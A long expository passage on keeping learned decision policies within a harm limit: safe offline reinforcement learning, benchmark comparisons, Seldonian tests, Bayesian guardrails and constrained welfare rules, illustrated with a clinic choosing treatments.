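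They tested MICE on four navigation tasks and four running tasks, with a limit of 25 and ten million training steps. Their learning curves show that MICE had fewer violations than the rival methods, with similar or better reward, and none during training on the running tasks. In a separate test on one navigation task, MICE also adapted to limits of 15 and 0.

One experiment replaced the surcharge with a constant of 3, 5 or 15. All three constants reduced reward, and violations were more frequent with 5 than with 3. A constant makes every state look worse by the same amount, so it doesn't help the policy tell dangerous states from harmless ones. A clinic that doubts its harm estimates therefore can't assume that a larger uniform margin during training will produce a safer policy. If the clinic is instead choosing from a finished list of plans, a larger margin can only remove plans from the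 list.

### Why an error in cost does more damage

An error shared by all the estimates doesn't change the ranking of plans, but if every estimate of harm is 1 day too low, a limit of 5 days will allow plans that cause 6 days of harm. Wu and colleagues and Guo and colleagues both point out that an inaccurate reward estimate can still be useful if it ranks actions correctly, whereas the learner compares estimated harm with a fixed limit.

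The same difference appears in the theorems that Tao and colleagues prove for FASP. They only need to show that reward estimates end up higher for every safe action than for every unsafe one, but they have to show that cost estimates reach a particular level.

Reward estimates must do slightly more than rank the treatments correctly for each patient, because a limit on total harm forces the clinic to compare gains across patients. Suppose that a stronger drug helps two equally common types of patient and does equal harm to both, and that the limit leaves room to give it to only one type. The drug raises the success rate by 30 points for the first type and by 10 for the second. If the clinic estimates these gains at 10 and 20 points, it still correctly ranks the stronger drug first for both types, but it gives the drug to the second type, which gains less. Patients then benefit less overall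 than they could have, though the harm stays within the limit.

Comparing estimated cost with the limit can be error-prone when the two are in different units. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, an episode lasts up to 1,000 steps and the limit is 10 units of cost per episode. The networks estimate discounted cost, with a factor of 0.99, so Guo and colleagues multiply the estimate by (1 − 0.99) × 1,000, or 10, before comparing it with the limit. A limit of 10 per episode therefore corresponds to a discounted cost of 1, and an error of 0.5 in the network's output is half the limit. The conversion also relies on the discounted average being typical of the whole episode, although late steps have almost no weight in that average.

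### When recorded practice is over the limit

Pessimism about reward moves a policy closer to the recorded behaviour. This is safe only if that behaviour is safe, and in the standard test data it often isn't. On the four running tasks that Guo and colleagues used, a policy that only imitated the data incurred between 4.4 and 19 times the permitted cost.

Guo and colleagues prove that their policy's harm is at most the harm of the recorded behaviour plus a term that depends on the distance between the two policies. If the physicians exceed the limit, so does this bound. The extra term is also very large. If the harm of each step is between 0 and 1, the discount factor is 0.99, and the smaller part of the term is ignored, a distance of 0.01 (measured by relative entropy) adds about 1,400, although total discounted harm can't exceed 100. The distance would have to be under five billionths to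 keep the addition below 1. The theorem supports staying close to a safe record in principle, but gives no usable figure for a policy that differs noticeably from the data.

Pessimism about harm can count against the same unfamiliar actions as pessimism about reward. Suppose that physicians prescribed a high dose at 400 visits, of which 24 led to a serious reaction, and a low dose at 10 visits, none of which did. The limit is 5%. The high dose fails because its observed rate is 6%. The low dose also fails, because the 95% upper bound on its rate is 26%. It would need 59 visits without a reaction to pass. A penalty on unfamiliar actions in the reward estimates favours the high dose. Both forms of pessimism therefore count against the low dose, which may be the only safe treatment in the files.

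Because no policy here brings the upper estimate of harm below the limit, a learner with a Lagrange multiplier keeps raising λ. It ends up ignoring reward and minimizing the upper estimate, which leads it to choose the high dose. A selection rule therefore needs a default for when no option passes, such as giving neither dose.

Guo and colleagues address part of the problem by gradually weakening the pull towards recorded behaviour. They compared three schedules and got the highest reward when the weight on the estimates grew with the square root of training time.

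They also have a rule for when the changes that raise reward conflict with those that reduce harm. Suppose the clinic can adjust the dose and the frequency of check-ups. One more unit of dose adds 4 to reward and 1 to harm, and one more unit of check-ups removes 1 from harm without affecting reward. Written as (dose, check-ups), the direction that raises reward fastest is (4, 0), and the one that reduces harm fastest is (−1, 1). The plain average of the two directions is (1.5, 0.5), which adds 6 to reward but adds 1 to harm.

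The rule first removes from each direction the part that works against the other, which leaves (2, 2) and (0, 1). Their average, (1, 1.5), adds 4 to estimated reward and takes 0.5 off estimated harm. The rule only resolves a conflict between the two estimates as they stand. If the estimated effect of the dose on harm is too small, the combined step can still increase the true harm.

### How often offline methods exceed the limit

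DSRL is a benchmark of recorded data for offline learning under a cost limit. Its tasks include moving in a circle without touching a boundary and running below a speed limit. The cost score is a policy's average cost divided by the limit, so a score above 1 means the policy exceeds the limit. The reward score is scaled so that 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest returns recorded for the task.

Tao and colleagues compared FASP with ten other methods on nine of these tasks. Besides CPQ and COptiDICE, the rivals included BCQ-Lag, which combines an offline method that favours recorded actions with a Lagrange multiplier, and two methods based on generative diffusion models. Of these two, TREBI optimises whole courses of action, and FISOR first learns from which states a policy can avoid all violations. The counts below follow from their results:

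| Method | Tasks over the limit, out of 9 | Average cost (limit = 1) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of all data | 9 | 4.11 | 0.57 |
| Imitation of safe data only | 2 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| BCQ-Lag | 9 | 8.35 | 0.76 |
| TREBI | 7 | 2.87 | 0.56 |
| COptiDICE | 6 | 4.20 | 0.50 |
| CPQ | 4 | 2.70 | 0.16 |
| FISOR | 1 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| FASP | 0 | 0.08 | 0.72 |

BCQ-Lag had the highest average reward but exceeded the cost limit on every task, with twice the average cost of plain imitation. It discourages unfamiliar actions and includes the limit in its objective, but it adds no margin to its cost estimates. These results fit the argument for a margin, although the methods differ in too many ways for the table to isolate the margin's effect.

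CPQ raises its cost estimates but still exceeded the limit on four tasks, and it did not gain high reward by doing so. On one of them, where a simulated drone flies in a circle, its cost was 28% over the limit and its reward was below the lowest return in the data. On a task outside those four, where a four-legged robot moves in a circle, it incurred no cost and earned no reward. CPQ was too lax on some tasks and far too strict on others, so no single change to the size of its margin would have fixed both problems.

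Imitating only the safe recorded runs is much simpler, and it broke the limit on just two tasks, but it needs enough safe runs to copy. When Tao and colleagues cut the data to a quarter in a driving simulator, this kind of imitation went over the limit, while FASP stayed within it.

Whether FASP's policies stay within the limit depends on the threshold score above which an action counts as unsafe. Tao and colleagues tested several thresholds on three tasks. At 0.95, all three policies exceeded the limit. At 0.75, two exceeded it, reaching 1.13 and 1.22 times the limit, and at 0.5 or less all three stayed within it. The researchers found these violations by running the policies in a simulator. A clinic that had chosen 0.75 would have found them only after using the policies on patients.

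Guo and colleagues tested DRCORL on four of DSRL's running tasks with a limit of 10:

| Task | Cost (limit = 1) | Reward | Cost of imitating the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.89 | 0.88 | 4.36 |
| Halfcheetah | 0.00 | 0.86 | 19.04 |
| Hopper | 0.79 | 0.68 | 12.14 |
| Walker2d | 0.30 | 0.74 | 5.38 |

DRCORL stayed within the limit on all four tasks, including when Guo and colleagues raised the limit to 20 and 30. BCQ-Lag and COptiDICE each exceeded the limit on three of the four tasks, and CPQ on one. However, an average cost at 89% of the limit leaves little room for error, and individual runs can be well over the limit. DRCORL also has an optional version that checks the policy's cost on a small number of new runs, but that version would not be purely offline.

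In both comparisons, the researchers tested their own method, and it was the only one with no violations. The two sets of results also disagree about older methods on shared tasks. For CPQ, Tao and colleagues report 15.31 times the permitted cost on the hopper task and 0.71 times on halfcheetah, while Guo and colleagues report 0.00 on hopper and 14.7 on halfcheetah. Different limits, settings or random starting points may explain the difference, but a reader of the first paper would trust CPQ on halfcheetah, where Guo and colleagues found it unsafe.

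## When a bound on harm still holds for the selected plan

On the DSRL tasks, methods that raised their estimates of harm still exceeded the limit in many cases. Nobody could have said beforehand how often they would, because their margins had no known error rate. A clinic whose upper bounds are valid for all its candidate plans at once can say more, by an argument with two premises:

1. With probability at least 1 − δ over the data the clinic might have collected, the true harm of every candidate plan is at or below its upper bound.
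2. The clinic selects only from plans whose upper bound is at or below the limit, and selects nothing if there are none.

So the clinic selects a plan over the limit with probability at most δ. As with the lower bounds on value, the reason for the choice doesn't matter, because the first premise covers every candidate. The clinic could choose the plan with the highest estimated usefulness, or even the riskiest plan available. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) proves the same conclusion for any choice from a list of settings that have passed a joint test, even one that depends on the data used for the test. But the list of candidates has to be complete before the clinic looks at those data, because a plan added afterwards has no valid bound.

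The argument fails if each bound is valid only separately. The harm of a plan named in advance then exceeds its bound with probability at most δ, but the clinic uses the data to select a plan, which favours plans whose bounds are too low. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2017) shows that the probability of selecting an unsafe option can be as high as δ times the number of options, up to a maximum of 1.

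### Twenty plans with 200 trials each

Suppose the limit is a 5% rate of serious reactions, and the clinic has tried each of 20 plans on a separate group of 200 patients, with independent results. The plug-in rule approves any plan with an observed rate of at most 5%, or 10 serious reactions in 200 patients.

The binomial distribution gives an exact upper bound. A plan with a true rate of 5% would cause 4 or fewer incidents 2.6% of the time and 5 or fewer 6.2% of the time. A separate 95% bound for each plan therefore allows at most 4 incidents. Dividing the 5% error equally among the 20 plans leaves 0.25% for each and lowers the limit to 2 incidents.

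| Rule | Incidents allowed | Plan just above 5% passes | At least one of 20 such plans passes | Plan with 2% harm passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | 10 | 58% | almost always | 99.7% |
| Separate 95% bounds | 4 | 2.6% | 41% | 63% |
| Bound shared over 20 plans | 2 | 0.23% | 4.6% | 24% |

With separate bounds, the clinic is wrong about any particular plan less than 5% of the time, yet 41% of the time it has at least one unsafe plan to choose from. The 41% figure depends on the trials being independent. If no two unsafe plans ever had lucky records at the same time, it would be 20 × 2.6%, or 53%. If all the plans were tried on the same patients and harmed the same ones, it would be only 2.6%. With the shared bound, the chance of having an unsafe plan to choose from stays below 5% in all these cases, because it is at most 20 × 0.23%, or 4.7%.

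The shared bound also rejects a plan with a true harm of 2% about three times in four. If the list has five such plans, though, at least one passes 74% of the time.

As with the 51 drugs, the 5% error rate applies to the whole procedure and not to each approval. Suppose that 19 of the 20 plans have a true harm just above the limit, the twentieth has a true harm of 2%, and the clinic prefers any of the 19 to the twentieth. With the shared bound, the clinic approves a plan over the limit 4.3% of the time, approves the safe plan 22% of the time, and otherwise approves nothing, so about one in six of its approvals is wrong.

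### Sharing the permitted error among plans

The equal split, like the one for the 51 drugs, relies on Boole's inequality, under which the probability of at least one of several errors is no more than the sum of their probabilities. The clinic can also give promising plans a larger share, as long as it fixes the shares before seeing the results. With equal shares, even a plan with no incidents in 200 trials would fail if the list had more than 1,426 plans, because a plan with a true harm of 5% has no incidents about 0.0035% of the time, which would be more than each plan's share.

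Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a way to avoid the split if the clinic can rank the plans by likely safety beforehand, for example by putting the lowest dose first. The clinic tests the plans in that order, each at the full 5%, and stops at the first failure. It can't approve any plan over the limit without approving the earliest such plan in the order, and the chance of that is at most 2.6%. A plan with 2% harm passes 63% of the time if it is first in the order, instead of 24% with the split. The advantage is smaller for later plans because the clinic reaches them only if all the earlier ones pass. If the first three plans all have 2% harm, the third passes only 25% of the time.

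Another method computed an upper bound on the risk at every setting at once, instead of only testing which settings were within the limit. Its guarantee was valid, but it performed poorly. It solves a harder problem than the clinic has, since the clinic can approve a plan without a good estimate of how harmful the rejected ones are.

Doses can vary continuously, which leaves infinitely many plans and no share of the error for each. The bound then has to depend on how much freedom the search has. Cannon (2017), in *Chance-constrained optimization with tight confidence bounds*, studies a convex version of the problem. In the clinic's terms, each plan sets the doses of several drugs, and for each of 200 sampled patients the clinic knows which combinations would cause harm. It picks the best combination that would harm none of the 200. The chance that this combination harms more than 5% of future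 patients is at most

probability of fewer than *d* incidents in 200 trials with a 5% rate

where *d* is the number of adjustable doses. This is 0.23% for three doses, 2.6% for five and 6.2% for six. Each additional dose therefore costs as much confidence as one more permitted incident does when the plan is fixed in advance.

The number of doses, *d*, matters because at most *d* of the sampled patients determine the best combination. Removing any of the others would leave the choice unchanged, so they in effect test it. The result requires that the safe combinations for each patient form a convex set, and that some combination is safe for everyone sampled. A neural network does not meet the convexity condition, and it has millions of parameters, so the limit corresponding to *d* would be too large to be useful.

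When a few patients rule out most of the useful plans, the clinic may want to leave them out of the sample. Cannon shows that the guaranteed confidence is lower if the optimiser picks which patients to drop than if they are dropped at random, because dropping the patients who rule out the most plans is itself a selection on the data.

### Testing on data that the search has not seen

The clinic can also avoid the multiplicity by choosing a single candidate with part of its data and testing it on the rest. Thomas and colleagues build their *Seldonian* algorithms this way, naming them after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. Such an algorithm has to satisfy

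probability that the algorithm returns a solution over the limit ≤ δ

In their main example, the algorithm uses 20% of the data to find a candidate and the other 80%, the test data, to compute an upper bound on its harm. If the bound is within the limit, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found". The test data had no influence on the choice, so the candidate is effectively a plan named in advance, and a separate bound is enough. The search is also pessimistic: to avoid proposing candidates that will fail, it predicts the test result with a larger margin than the test uses. A mistake in that prediction wastes data but doesn't affect the guarantee.

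For the clinic's 20 plans, this split leaves 40 trials per plan for choosing and 160 for testing. The test allows up to 3 incidents, so a plan with a 2% harm rate passes 60% of the time. But the clinic has to choose that plan first, and the plan has no incidents in its 40 trials only 45% of the time. If the other 19 plans have harm rates just above the limit, two or three of them will typically have no incidents either. The clinic will often choose one of these, and it will almost always fail the test. Splitting the data works best when other knowledge already points to a good candidate.

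Exact or distribution-free bounds can require a lot of data. Hoeffding's inequality adds 8.7 percentage points to the observed rate after 200 trials, so no plan could pass a 5% limit. Thomas and colleagues therefore propose *quasi-Seldonian* algorithms, which use approximate bounds such as Student's t-test, and they warn that the stated error rate then holds only approximately. The approximation is poor for rare harms. A 95% t-test bound would allow 6 incidents in the clinic's 200 trials, and a plan with a true harm rate just above the limit would pass 12% of the time. If no incidents are observed, the bound is zero regardless of the number of trials, because the results don't vary.

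In a simulation of type 1 diabetes, Thomas and colleagues had algorithms adjust the insulin that a patient injects before meals. The limit on harm was the prevalence of dangerously low blood sugar under the patient's existing treatment. A standard learner, whose reward included a penalty for low blood sugar, often proposed treatments that made the problem worse. Their algorithm never did in 200 trials, and it could find improvements with three to six months of data. No failures in 200 trials is consistent with a failure rate of up to 1.5%. The method fits this problem well because the patient can keep the existing treatment if the algorithm finds no solution, but some decisions have no such default. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies the same three steps (dividing the data, choosing a candidate and testing it) to learning from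 people's preferences.

The guarantee covers one use of the test data. If a clinic's first candidate fails, the clinic will want to test its next choices in turn until one passes. If every candidate's harm is just above the limit and each has its own 200 trials, the chance that at least one passes reaches 50% after 26 attempts. To allow for this, the clinic can fix the number of attempts in advance and divide the allowed error probability among them. With five attempts at 1% each, the number of incidents allowed per test falls from 4 to 3.

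Even this correction can fail if the clinic tests different plans on the same patients. It is valid as long as the clinic learns only whether each plan passed. If the staff see which patients had reactions and design the next plan around them, that plan depends on the test data and could have been any of a very large number of plans. The clinic then needs new patients, or a bound that covers every plan the staff might have designed.

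### The worst case over plausible models

The clinic can instead apply Li, Ma and Srebro's argument about plausible models to harm. Each plan's upper bound is then the highest harm that any plausible model predicts for it. If the set of plausible models includes the true one with probability at least 1 − δ, all the bounds hold at once with at least that probability, even for plans nobody has thought of yet. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a finite version of this method for a system that learns by acting. It samples several models of the environment and allows only policies whose predicted harm is below a slightly reduced limit in every model.

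Bengio and colleagues develop this idea for their guardrail, where each model is a theory with a probability given the data. To decide which theories are plausible, they go down the list from the most probable. They keep a theory if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those above it. Suppose that four theories remain for one of the clinic's plans:

| Theory | Probability given the data | Predicted harm |
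|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 2% |
| B | 30% | 3% |
| C | 8% | 9% |
| D | 2% | 40% |

With α = 0.1, the guardrail keeps only theories A and B, and the bound is 3%. With α = 0.05, it also keeps C, and the bound is 9%. With α = 0.01, it keeps all four, and the bound is 40%. The probability-weighted average over the theories is 3.6%, so the guardrail with α = 0.1 is less cautious than averaging, even though it takes the worst case over the theories it keeps.

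The guarantee requires α to be smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory. If the four theories started out equally likely and δ is 5%, α must be below 0.0125. Theory D, which has a 2% chance of being right, then counts, and the clinic rejects the plan because of it.

The proof tracks the probability assigned to the true theory as data arrive. This probability can fall by bad luck, but its inverse doesn't rise on average when the true theory generates the data. By Ville's inequality, the inverse therefore has a chance of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's probability never falls below δ times its starting value, and a small enough α keeps the theory in the set forever.

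The resulting bound holds for all actions and at all times with a single error probability δ. The data don't have to be independent, and can come from an agent that changes its behaviour as it learns. An agent can therefore search indefinitely for an action that passes, and check the bound after every new observation, without weakening the guarantee as repeated tests on held-out data would.

Bengio and colleagues also prove that, for independent data, it is eventually enough to use the harm predicted by one theory, the one with the highest product of probability and predicted harm. Once the true theory is the most probable, another theory can have a higher product only if it predicts more harm. The theorem doesn't specify how much data this takes. In the example, the rule would pick A and give a harm of 2%, which is too low if any other theory is true.

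These results assume that the true theory is on the list from the start and that the system can compute the probabilities exactly. Both assumptions held in the exploding-options experiment from the first section. The agent there started with 1,024 equally likely theories, so the guarantee is informative only if α is below 1/1,024.

Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes for each guardrail. When α was close to zero, the guardrail blocked almost every option, so the agent rarely exploded but earned little. When α was close to 1, explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, the guardrail did about as well as one that averages over theories, sometimes earning less with more explosions and sometimes earning more with fewer. The theorem therefore supports only the most cautious settings, not those that worked as a compromise.

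The experiment also tested how often the bound was above the true probability of harm when the agent chose options at random. For larger values of α, this happened considerably more often than the theory guaranteed, but only because of the less dangerous options. For options that exploded half the time, a large α usually gave a bound that was too low. An optimiser would tend to choose these options, because the dangerous options in this experiment also gave high rewards.

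Computing the set of plausible theories is much harder than estimating their probabilities, and Bengio and colleagues expect to need neural networks for both in realistic problems. They list correcting for the networks' errors as an open problem. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI, with Bayesian reasoning over theories as a core part. The system gives more weight to theories that are simple and fit the data.

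*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), the most recent version of the proposal, gives a different kind of guarantee. It describes a network trained to approximate the probability of any statement given the data, without being rewarded for the effects of its predictions. A guardrail withholds an output if the network predicts that releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a threshold, compared with giving no answer. The limit is relative, so a threshold that lets the probability of harm rise from 1% to 2% would also let it rise from 10% to 18%.

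Under the theorem's assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a network that would cause harm by underestimating harm in a coordinated way across many questions. This addresses the worry that the risk estimator might be working towards some goal. The theorem defines safety relative to the probabilities a perfect reasoner would assign given the data, and it does not cover harm from mistakes due to limited data, which the 2024 bound was meant to cover.

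### Why the selected plan ends up near the limit

A valid bound keeps harm below the limit but gives the clinic no reason to reduce it further. If stronger doses are both more useful and more harmful, the most useful plan that passes will be close to the limit. The margin keeps the plan's harm well below the limit only while data are scarce. For a single plan, a 95% bound allows an observed rate of up to 2% after 200 trials, about 4.2% after 2,000 and about 4.7% after 20,000. A clinic with more data may therefore choose a more harmful plan and still follow its own rule.

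Thomas and colleagues observed this in algorithms that predict applicants' performance subject to a limit on discrimination between two groups. With large amounts of data, the solutions tended towards a level of discrimination just under the limit, although, as they point out, the real aim was to discriminate as little as possible. They suggest adding a penalty for discrimination to the objective that guides the search and leaving the test on separate data unchanged. A clinic could penalise harm in the same way. If it set the penalty too low, it would get a plan near the limit, but the test would still reject plans over the limit with the stated probability. In the methods of the previous section, by contrast, the multiplier λ alone had to keep the policy within the limit.

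The clinic should therefore set the limit at a rate of harm it would accept in practice. If the limit is 5%, the clinic should be prepared for close to 50 serious reactions per 1,000 patients.

### From an error rate to a total probability of harm

A patient can come to harm under a plan that is within the limit, or because the clinic approved a plan that isn't. If κ is the limit on the probability of harm, then before the clinic sees its data,

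probability that a future patient is harmed ≤ (1 − δ) × κ + δ

This assumes that the default treatment, used when no plan passes, is also within the limit. With κ and δ both at 5%, the total is 9.75%, nearly twice the limit. *Learn then Test* shows that the actual failure rate can be about as high as δ. In an image-recognition experiment with δ = 10%, one of its testing procedures exceeded the permitted risks in 10% of repetitions.

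The formula allows for the worst case, in which a wrongly approved plan harms everyone. Such large errors are extremely unlikely when the bound comes from counting incidents. A plan with a true harm of 10% has 4 or fewer incidents in 200 trials only about 8 times in a million. A bound that comes from a set of models may not offer this protection, because if the true model is outside the set, the guarantee doesn't limit how harmful the selected plan can be.

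This matters most when the limit is very low. If the permitted risk of a catastrophe is one in a million but δ is 5%, the guarantee allows a total risk of about 5%, and the limit contributes almost nothing to it. For the total to be comparable to the limit, δ has to be about as small as the limit. When the bound comes from counting incidents, showing that a risk is below one in a million takes 3 million trials without an incident for δ = 5% and 13.8 million for a δ of one in a million, which is less than five times as many. With the bound of Bengio and colleagues, lowering δ means lowering α in proportion. The system then has to consider far less plausible theories, and any one of them can predict enough harm to block the action.

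The risk of error also grows when an organisation repeats the procedure. A clinic that selects treatments for 20 illnesses, using separate data and δ = 5% for each, would have up to a 64% chance of approving at least one plan over its limit. *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part I)* (Geng and Xie, 2019) describes the corresponding problem for a decision that must satisfy several constraints. Dividing the total permitted risk among the constraints is safe by Boole's inequality, but Geng and Xie note that a good division is usually hard to find.

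A bound on expected harm doesn't need two separate probabilities, because it averages over both patients and the datasets the clinic might have had. *Conformal Policy Control* describes such bounds as tighter on average than Seldonian ones, but occasionally violated. A clinic concerned with the total number of patients harmed might prefer the bound on expected harm, while a regulator who has to certify one particular plan would have more reason to want the high-probability bound.

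## What keeping within the limit costs in usefulness

A rule that adds a margin to every estimate of harm rejects some plans that are within the limit, and these may be the most useful on the list. Very large margins limited CAL's reward in the same way. How much usefulness the clinic can lose depends on how accurate its estimates are and which plans lie just below the limit.

### A limit tightened by twice the error

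Suppose that, with probability at least 1 − δ, all the clinic's estimates of harm are within w of the truth, and that the clinic adds w to each before comparing it with the limit κ. As with the lower bounds on value, a plan's bound can then miss the truth by at most twice the margin, so every plan with a true harm of at most κ − 2w passes. If the clinic knows how useful each plan is and picks the most useful one that passes,

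loss ≤ (usefulness of the best plan with harm ≤ κ) − (usefulness of the best plan with harm ≤ κ − 2w)

If the clinic also has to estimate usefulness, with errors of up to v, the loss can be larger by 2v.

The same reasoning applies if the clinic compares its raw estimates with some other threshold:

| A plan passes if its estimate is at most | True harm of the selected plan is at most | Selected plan is at least as useful as the best plan with harm up to |
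|---|---|---|
| κ − w (pessimism) | κ | κ − 2w |
| κ (plug-in) | κ + w | κ − w |
| κ + w | κ + 2w | κ |

The two guarantees are 2w apart in every row. Moving the threshold improves one and weakens the other, and only more accurate estimates improve both.

If usefulness rises smoothly with harm, the loss shrinks smoothly as w shrinks. Suppose the limit is 5%, the plans are doses of one drug, and each extra percentage point of harm comes with a 4-point increase in the success rate. The clinic then loses at most 8 points of success when w is 1 point, and at most 2 when w is 0.25.

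Suppose there are only two plans and the limit on harm is 5%. A mild drug works for 60% of patients and harms 2%, and a strong drug works for 72% and harms 4.9%. The clinic may have to use the mild drug, which works for 12 percentage points fewer patients, until w, the half-width of the 95% interval for the strong drug's harm rate, falls to 0.05 percentage points. That takes data on about 700,000 patients. If the strong drug's true harm rate is exactly 5%, no amount of data is enough, because a valid 95% upper bound will fall within the limit at most 5% of the time.

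### When the best plan is exactly at the limit

Sun (2024), in *Empirical Welfare Maximization with Constraints*, proves that no other rule avoids this problem either. In the paper, a government wants to offer a benefit to the people who would gain most from it, within a budget, and has to estimate both gains and costs from an experiment. Sun wants the probability of choosing a policy that exceeds the budget and the probability of falling noticeably short of the best affordable policy to both go to zero as the data grow. No rule can achieve both uniformly, meaning at a rate that holds across a broad class of possible populations.

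The argument compares two situations that are hard to distinguish from the data. Suppose the clinic has data on 10,000 patients, and its rule picks the strong drug 95% of the time when the drug's true harm is exactly 5%. If the true harm were 5.02%, a tenth of a standard error higher, the data would look almost the same, so the rule would still pick the drug at least 94% of the time, breaking the limit each time. With a million patients, the same argument works for a harm of 5.002%.

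The proof assumes that the best plan within the limit uses all of it, that no plan of nearly equal value is safely below it, and that any excess, however small, counts as a failure. A clinic that can accept 5.1% can avoid the conflict, given enough data, by setting its threshold slightly above 5%, as in the last row of the table.

The plug-in rule fails on both counts in one of Sun's examples, adapted here to the clinic. Suppose the clinic treats everyone whose blood pressure is above a cut-off. Patients with the highest pressure sometimes react badly to the drug, those in a middle range never do, and those below that range sometimes do. Treating the whole first group brings total harm exactly to the limit, so the best cut-off also includes the middle group, which benefits at no extra harm. If the clinic slightly overestimates harm in the first group, it stops before the middle group and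 loses all of that benefit. If it slightly underestimates that harm, it continues into the third group and exceeds the limit. Each happens about half the time, however many patients the clinic has data on.

Sun offers a rule for each priority. The "mistake-controlling" rule in the 2021 version of Sun's paper tightens the estimated budget to allow for error, so it usually stays within the true budget but can give up welfare. The "trade-off" rule may exceed the budget, but only when the extra benefit is worth more than the assumed cost of the overrun.

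Sun applied both rules to Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes, using data from an experiment in Oregon. The rules could set a different income threshold for each number of children, as long as the total cost didn't exceed its current level. Costs varied so much between households that the mistake-controlling rule set eligibility below the current level. The trade-off rule extended eligibility for many households, especially those with children. A clinic that used a trade-off rule would weigh each reaction above 5% against the benefit of treatment, so it would no longer have a fixed limit.

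### Data for rare harms

When the limit is low, most of the price is in data. If the clinic shares a 5% error equally among 20 plans, as in the previous section, each plan gets 0.25%. A plan with no incidents in n trials passes if

(1 − κ)ⁿ ≤ 0.0025

This takes 597 trials per plan for a limit of 1% and 5,989 for a limit of 0.1%, or about 12,000 and 120,000 trials for all 20 plans. A single plan named in advance would need 299 and 2,995 trials respectively, so comparing 20 plans only about doubles the number of trials each plan needs.

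These figures are minimums because they apply only if no incidents occur during the trials. A plan with a true harm of 0.5%, half the 1% limit, has only a 5% chance of completing 597 trials without an incident. The clinic would need roughly 5,000 trials of this plan to give it a 90% chance of passing, and could then allow about 32 incidents.

### Limiting how many patients exceed a budget

Kim and Jang measured the price of a limit in five settings in *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (August 2026). Their limit is on the total cost of each patient's whole course of treatment, such as the 5 hospital days a year in the first section. They compare three rules, all of which pick the most useful plan that passes:

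- The mean rule requires the estimated mean cost to be within the budget.
- The upper-bound rule requires the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation to be within the budget.
- The chance-constraint rule requires the estimated share of patients who exceed the budget to be at most a stated tolerance.

The second rule uses the standard deviation of the cost across patients. This mainly reflects randomness in outcomes, so the margin doesn't disappear as data accumulate.

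Kim and Jang prefer the third rule because a limit on the mean can't distinguish between plans like A and B in the first section. Two plans can also differ only in how the harms at separate visits are related. Suppose each of two visits leads to one hospital day with probability one half, and the budget is one day. If the same patients react badly both times, half of them exceed the budget. If the reactions are independent, a quarter do. Both cases have a mean of one day and the same distribution of hospital days at each visit, so the clinic has to use data from whole courses of treatment to estimate what share of patients will exceed the budget.

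The chance-constraint rule is a plug-in rule, because it compares the estimated overrun rate with the tolerance and adds no margin for estimation error. Kim and Jang bound that error by a slack w, which they write as δ. The formula for w is the same as for the 51 drugs' margin, except that n is now the number of independent patients and k is the number of plans. With probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the allowed failure probability and not their slack, every plan that passes has a true overrun rate of at most the tolerance plus w, a total they call the certified ceiling.

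The slack can be large. Their fifth setting uses a trial of Drink Less, an app for reducing alcohol consumption, with 349 participants and 17 candidate policies for sending notifications. The slack there is about 0.10 at 95% confidence, so a nominal tolerance of 20% guarantees only that the overrun rate is at most about 30%.

They also bound the loss in usefulness, but relative to the best plan at a tolerance lower by w, as in the plug-in row of the table. They cite Sun's 2026 journal version to explain why a bound relative to the best plan at the stated tolerance can't hold uniformly.

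### Violations and regret in the simulations

In the other four settings, Kim and Jang could compute the true cost and outcome of every plan. Two simulate sepsis treatment and tumour growth. The third combines real intensive-care records with simulated outcomes, and the fourth uses NASA degradation data to model jet-engine overhauls. Depending on the setting, the cost is the number of treatments, doses or crew-hours, and the outcome is survival, tumour control or running without an unplanned failure.

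Kim and Jang added random errors of 15% to the true values before applying the rules, and set the tolerance to 20%. A violation in their results means that the selected plan's true *mean* cost is over the budget. Regret is the shortfall in outcome, in percentage points, against the best plan whose true mean cost is within the budget. The last column averages the results they report with no added error:

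| Setting | Mean rule: violations | Mean rule: regret | Chance-constraint rule: violations | Chance-constraint rule: regret | The same, no added error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 8.0% | 2.5 | 0.00% | 16.9 | 14.3 |
| Tumour | 15.2% | 0.5 | 0.02% | 11.1 | 5.9 |
| Intensive care | 7.3% | 3.5 | 0.00% | 14.9 | 10.7 |
| Engines | 5.3% | 0.4 | 0.21% | 9.5 | 8.6 |

Most of the 16.9 points of regret in the sepsis setting come from limiting how many patients exceed the budget, when the benchmark limits only the mean. This part of the regret, 14.3 points, remains even when the rule has the true costs. More data would not reduce it, but a higher tolerance would. None of the regret comes from pessimism about estimates, because the rule has no margin for estimation error.

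The engine setting has a jump like the one between the mild and strong drugs. Only two maintenance schedules stayed within the budget of three crew-hours on average. The better one exceeded the budget 24.8% of the time, so a tolerance of 20% ruled it out and lost 51 points even without added error. If the crew-hours were known exactly, a tolerance of 25% would have allowed it.

Kim and Jang also varied the tolerance. In the sepsis setting, with a budget of 12 treatments, they found:

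| Tolerance | Regret | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 46.4 | 0% |
| 5% | 42.0 | 0% |
| 10% | 36.4 | 0% |
| 20% | 26.6 | 0% |
| 30% | 16.9 | 0% |
| 40% | 8.9 | 0.1% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 19.4% |
| 70% | −12.9 | 97.3% |
| 100% | −15.1 | 99.2% |

Regret is negative in the last two rows because the rule selects plans that the benchmark excludes for exceeding the budget on average. At a tolerance of 20%, the limit on treatments lowers survival by 26.6 points. A hospital that saw this figure might well raise the budget or the tolerance, which is a good reason to compute the whole table before setting either.

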